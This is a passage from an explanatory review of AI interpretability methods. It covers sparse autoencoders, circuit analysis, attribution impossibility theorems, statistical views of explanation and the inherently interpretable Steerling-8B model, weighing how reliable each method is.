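| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
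| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The near-random version could still learn quite a lot. Its directions could move until their cosine similarity to the starting values fell to 0.8, so training could determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length. The part of the SAE that determines when each feature is active could also learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version. Training the directions therefore helps, but an SAE can get a respectable score on a causal test with random directions.

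Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well. The fourth kind recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a verdict against the method.

### Incompatible explanations that all pass

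A stricter test doesn't always leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

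Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. When they instead used interchange interventions to search the network for two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

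The large total partly reflects the counting method. A circuit with one unnecessary connection can still compute XOR, so many of the 85 may differ only slightly. But choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. These are tiny networks, and nobody has made a comparable count in a language model, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

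Interchange interventions have a further weakness when researchers don't know where a network stores the variable they are looking for. In that case, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the network's activity so that the variable sits in one part of it. They swap that part between two prompts, reverse the map and check the network's answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any hypothesis pass this test.

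The experiment again used indirect object identification, this time to test on Pythia models the simple hypothesis that the model records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses its answer accordingly. With a flexible map, the interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time in language models with random weights. Those models couldn't do the task, so the map must have produced most of the effect.

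Two checks help catch this. One is to use linear maps, which are much less flexible. They did not find the algorithm in the random version of a 410-million-parameter model, and their success rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy during training. The other is to test the maps on names that weren't in their training data. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the flexible maps failed. Most mechanistic studies already use linear maps, so this result doesn't undermine all of them. But Sutter and colleagues can't give a principled reason for allowing only linear maps, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly.

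### Steering a model through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change the output exactly as predicted without using the model's normal mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activity instead of the whole component.

Suppose the activity has two coordinates. The first is 1 when Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 when John does, but no later component uses it. The second could change the model's answer, but it is 0 for both sentences. The activity is therefore (1, 0) for the Mary sentence and (−1, 0) for the John sentence. A researcher then patches along the diagonal between the two coordinates, copying the value from the Mary sentence into the John sentence. This adds 1 to both coordinates, giving (0, 1). The nonzero second coordinate changes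 the answer, so the diagonal looks like the place where the model stores the order of the names, even though the model never uses this pathway in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object task. They also showed how to avoid the mistake. They used Wang and colleagues' earlier findings about the circuit to find a different direction that does carry the order of the names, then confirmed its role with further experiments.

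Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, according to Méloux and colleagues' summary, that a direction found in this way still lets researchers predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a chatbot, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the steps of an explanation to match the model's own.

### Older attribution ideas on a newer benchmark

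MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares mechanistic methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method locates the components and connections behind a behaviour. The best methods on that part used attribution or learned which components to switch off. One of the strongest, a version of edge attribution patching, uses integrated gradients, a technique from 2017.

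Integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking when Hooker and colleagues used it to rank the pixels of photographs. It probably does better on MIB partly because the calculation can start from a more natural input. On photographs, it usually starts from a blank image, which is unlike anything the network normally sees. For a circuit, it can start from a similar prompt with different names, so the score estimates the effect of swapping the activity between two ordinary prompts, which is close to what the benchmark tests.

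This success is evidence against the view that causal testing made attribution obsolete. Gradients can estimate the effect of an intervention with little computation, though the estimate's accuracy depends on what the researcher changes and what the change is compared with. The success doesn't make the saliency maps that failed on photographs any more reliable, and a list of important connections still doesn't explain what those connections compute.

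The other part of MIB tests how well a method finds the variable that a model uses in a task. A method trained with examples of the variable did best. SAE features did no better than neurons, although they were supposed to be easier to interpret.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, also from 2025, combine attribution with newer tools. Jack Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model with a substitute built from more interpretable features, then traced how those features influenced one another and the output. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features in the original model with California ones, and the answer became "Sacramento".

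Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement rather than a pass rate on a causal test. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. But reporting the failures is an improvement on the many older papers that offered only selected examples.

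### Google DeepMind and the case for usefulness

Some researchers have responded to these problems by changing the goal. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Simple linear probes trained directly on the model's activity did better, so the team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues on the same team described a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where they can measure whether interpretability helps.

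A probe would fail a strict demand for causal faithfulness, but this may not matter if the probe is used to flag dangerous prompts. Such a monitor needs to catch those prompts, including new kinds, and a company can test this without knowing how the model works.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat this pragmatic approach as one of six research orientations, alongside an ambitious one that still aims for complete mechanistic understanding. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic methods for safety. A tool that is useful on one task still carries that risk if people describe it as an account of how the model thinks.

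Méloux and colleagues offer a philosophical defence of accepting several explanations of a network instead of seeking a single true one. These explanations may be able to coexist like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this view but argues that researchers still need statistical checks, because a method can look useful on a benchmark even when a random version would do as well. The paper also reasonably argues that researchers who still want the one true algorithm need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

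For many analyses, the extra computation is a poor reason to leave out a better baseline. According to the same paper, researchers can randomise part of a trained model or scramble its activity without any retraining. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic significance test, since a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05.

### Who meets the standard

Mechanistic researchers apply part of their own standard. They routinely use interventions in work on circuits, and several of the groups that found the faults described here work on mechanistic interpretability themselves. Researchers also say that an explanation should be complete, beat a random baseline and rule out rival explanations, but they still mostly don't apply these stronger requirements. Wang and colleagues did test completeness, and reported that their circuit failed. Many SAE studies relied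 on feature descriptions that a random network can match.

It is unfair to dismiss SHAP or LIME for lacking a kind of proof that newer methods mostly lack too. SHAP can correctly identify which words mattered even if nobody can identify a unique circuit. But a bank can't defend giving a wrong reason for refusing a loan by pointing out that SAEs also have problems, and saliency maps that barely change when someone randomises the network's weights are still poor explanations.

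These failures also don't depend on the difficulty of explaining generated text. Méloux and colleagues found their incompatible explanations in networks with a handful of neurons and a single yes-or-no output, and the indirect-object task involves choosing between two names. If mechanistic methods struggle with strict tests even in these simple cases, then the fact that older methods struggle with the same kind of test on a chatbot is weak evidence that generative models made those methods worse.

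## Mathematical limits that hold for any model

Part of the problem comes from explanation itself. Researchers have proved that some kinds of explanation can mislead people about any sufficiently flexible model, whether or not the model generates text. Even a small credit model can be flexible enough.

### Two credit models with the same score

Suppose two models estimate the chance of repayment from income alone. Both give 45% to an applicant who earns $30,000 and 60% to a typical applicant who earns $50,000. Income is the only feature, so SHAP has to attribute the whole 15-point shortfall to it in both models.

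In the first model, the chance of repayment rises steadily with income, so a raise of $4,000 increases the applicant's chance to 48%. In the second, the chance dips to 40% at $34,000 before climbing to 60%, so the same raise lowers it. The SHAP score is −15 in both models, so the applicant can't use it to work out which one the bank is using.

The reverse can also happen. A third model matches the first up to $40,000 but climbs faster after that, reaching 70% at $50,000. Income now scores −25, although a $4,000 raise has the same effect as in the first model.

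Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for some comparison data:

sum of scores = prediction for this input − average prediction for the comparison data

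A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the comparison data must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. In the example, the user asks about a $4,000 raise, and the typical applicant earns $20,000 more. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

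Now suppose someone looks only at the scores and has to decide whether a higher income raises or lowers the prediction. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a model in which it lowers the prediction, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising one in which it raises it. Under the conditions above, every possible decision rule satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "lowers" gives 1 + 0 = 1. So no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

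This result describes how each rule performs on the models where it does worst, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, and found that for one simple family of curves and certain comparison data, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on real data, training ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the scores could be used to predict which direction raised the output and whether the feature mattered much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

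This is evidence about ordinary credit models, which the experiments on deliberately deceptive classifiers didn't provide, and it is bad news for anyone who uses SHAP to advise applicants. SHAP calculates its scores correctly but, as with the insurance premium, it is a mistake to read a score as a forecast of what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

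### What the theorem leaves alone

If the model is linear, SHAP's scores show how it responds to a change. A gradient measures this response for any smooth model, if the change is small enough. Despite the theorem, the bank can also answer the question directly by entering the higher income and running the model again.

Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this brute-force approach to testing whether a feature matters at all. A tester tries random nearby values and reports an effect if the output changes. The test never reports an effect that isn't there, and the chance of missing a real one shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, provided there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. But it can take a lot of computation. In their example, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the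 number of features that change together.

It is not entirely clear how far the theorem applies to language models. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for inputs that take more than a few distinct values, but a test that either keeps or deletes a word has only two. Word scores can still mislead, as the score for "good" in "not good" did, but that problem comes from averaging over combinations of words, not from distant comparison data. Methods such as ContextCite, which delete sentences and check their predictions against new deletions, are also closer to the brute-force approach than to taking advice from a SHAP chart.

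The theorem's proof covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore overstates the result when it says that no attribution method can have all the properties people would intuitively want across broad classes of models.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation the way a statistician treats an estimate. A researcher has to choose which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations to allow, and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error:

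error of an explanation = average, over the chosen questions, of the gap between its answer and the network's

For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when the researcher removes everything outside the circuit. The allowed explanations would be all subsets of the network's components, and the error would be the difference between that output and the full network's output.

The paper distinguishes four ways to fail:

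- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed or the sample, as when LIME ranks features differently on two runs.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best allowed explanation fits badly. One score per word can't describe "not good", however carefully someone computes it.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as happened with the tiny XOR networks.
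- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe shows that a network's activity contains information about sentiment, and the researcher claims that the network uses it.

Better statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with randomised networks catch many mismatches. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem because more data of the same kind doesn't help. It affects the two main families of methods for opposite reasons.

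Probes, sparse autoencoders and feature attributions suffer from underspecification, meaning that the evidence fits many different explanations. Many different probes can predict the same labels, and many different internal processes can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The usual remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example by requiring them to be simple.

Methods that intervene on components suffer from overdetermination, where a behaviour has several causes, each sufficient alone. The paper's example is a network with one input, either 0 or 1, and two internal components, A and B, that both copy the input. The network outputs 1 if at least one component is 1. The remedy for overdetermination is to test the network more thoroughly.

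With an input of 1, removing either A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other still produces the 1. A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, yet removing both breaks the network. The table shows what happens when a researcher instead looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0.

| Test | Whole network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit A and B |
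|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the ordinary tests in the first two rows. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single one, because A and B are interchangeable. Only the tests in the last two rows distinguish the circuit that contains both.

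Someone who saw only the first two rows should report that either pathway is enough and that the evidence can't distinguish between them. That answer is good enough for many purposes, but papers announcing "the circuit" don't usually give it. The interventions to try are also obvious in this toy network, but in a large one a backup may become active only in certain contexts, and the paper leaves open how to find the interventions that would expose it.

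### Explanations simpler than the model

According to *The Explainability Trilemma*, a post in the newsletter Burden of Proof, Shrisha Rao used information theory in 2025 to prove that an explanation simpler than a model must disagree with the model on at least one input. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce the model or explanation.

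If an explanation gave the same answer as the model on every possible input, it would be a program that reproduces the model's behaviour, so that behaviour couldn't be more complex than the explanation. An explanation that is simpler than the model's behaviour must therefore be wrong on at least one input.

This result is a more exact form of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that a paragraph can't capture terabytes of model, but it doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong or by how much. File size is also a poor guide to complexity in this sense, since a network with billions of weights that always answered "yes" would have a short, perfect explanation.

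In the post's example of a model that reads retinal scans, a simple explanation might match the model on every scan a doctor will ever see and fail only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. The explanation could stop matching the model if the clinic starts seeing different patients or buys a new scanner, so someone has to keep checking it.

Rao also derives a trilemma for regulators, who can't guarantee unrestricted model capability, simple explanations and low explanation error at once. The post argues that rules such as the EU's AI Act implicitly assume all three are possible together. Whether the Act does so depends on how one reads it. It requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, which doesn't obviously call for an explanation that is right about every input. LIME wasn't designed to give such an explanation either,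 since it describes the model only near one case.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all hold together. It recommends giving up complete faithfulness in most applications. The proof covers only perfectly faithful explanations, and the paper leaves limits on approximate ones to future work. Neither proof rules out a much weaker requirement, such as a bank's need to get the two main reasons for a refusal right.

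### A model trained to be explained

If perfect faithfulness is impossible, researchers can still require an explanation to predict the effects of stated interventions within a stated tolerance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses this standard, and Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to meet it.

An extra stage just before Steerling's output splits the model's internal activity into concepts. About 33,000 of them have labels that Guide Labs prepared before training, and the model learns roughly three times as many unlabelled ones itself. Whatever the concepts miss goes into a remainder. The score of each possible next token is the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

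Suppose the token "refuse" scores 4.0, of which 2.5 comes from a concept labelled "debt", 1.0 from "missed payments", 0.3 from unlabelled concepts and 0.2 from the remainder. Deleting the "debt" contribution at this stage lowers the score by exactly 2.5, so the tolerance for this intervention is zero. No SHAP chart for an ordinary language model can achieve zero tolerance.

But even meaningless concepts would give an exact sum, because any quantity equals some chosen parts plus whatever is left over. The explanation's value depends on how much the concepts explain and whether their labels are right. After the main stages of training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. Another AI model rated how well each label fit the tokens its concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

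The explanation also starts late in the computation. It can show that "debt" raised the score for "refuse", but not why the model activated "debt". The ordinary network, which contains about 96% of the parameters, determines that activation. The explanation also covers only one token's score at one step, so it doesn't explain a whole letter.

Interventions at earlier layers were much less predictable. When Guide Labs added a concept's direction there after the first stage of training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was applied. The team attributed this to the lack of such interventions in training. After it added some, the presence of the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the quality of the text rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Prompting the earlier version for the concept had produced a text quality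 of 1.59.

Steerling uses integrated gradients to identify which parts of the input mattered, the question SHAP and LIME were built to answer. Bilodeau's theorem covers this method. Guide Labs defines a word's importance as the change in the output when a mask replaces the word, but integrated gradients can give a different number. It follows a path of blends between the mask and the word, and training included only the two ends of that path. None of the Steerling paper's four main interpretability measures tests whether these word scores predict the effect of masking.

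Steerling's training on masked text may be a bigger advantage for input explanations, because it makes the brute-force method of masking a word and rerunning the model much more reliable than it is on most language models.

### What it costs

Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models, one with the concept stage and one without, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The paper reports that the stage's effect on performance is small and stays constant as the models scale up.

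The full-size Steerling model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged from 48.2% to 67.3%, but their developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability lowers performance. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3. All these models are far weaker than today's leading systems. Steerling also required labelling about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text with concepts.

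So Steerling meets the strict standard for one kind of intervention, largely because Guide Labs designed the model around it. This is consistent with the limits above, because the exact explanation of a single token's score can involve up to 160 concepts and a remainder, and a user who reads only the top five gets an approximation. Steerling's design also doesn't help a bank that has already bought a chatbot trained in the usual way.

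### Whether size makes the limits worse

Once a model is flexible enough for Bilodeau's theorem to apply, the guarantee is already no better than guessing, so making the model larger can't worsen it. This holds for both a small credit network and a chatbot, at least for features that vary continuously. This limit is therefore no reason to single out generative models.

Methods that can mislead in principle may still work in practice. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, gradients and LIME helped on some tables but not on images. The researchers suspect this is because networks trained on tables often learn quite simple functions. If they are right, these methods may work well on a modest credit model and badly on a model that has learned something more complicated, as a chatbot almost certainly has.

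Redundancy might have a similar effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes overdetermination to large systems with many interacting parts, and the number of rival circuits in the tiny XOR networks grew quickly with width. But the paper's own example needs only two components, so the problem can arise in small models too.

Guide Labs found the opposite trend in models built to be explained. All four of its interpretability measures improved with more computing power, although overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts got worse again after instruction training. These measures don't count backup pathways, and the models aren't typical. Researchers could test whether ordinary models become more redundant as they grow by removing the same share of components from models of several sizes and recording how often each behaviour survives.
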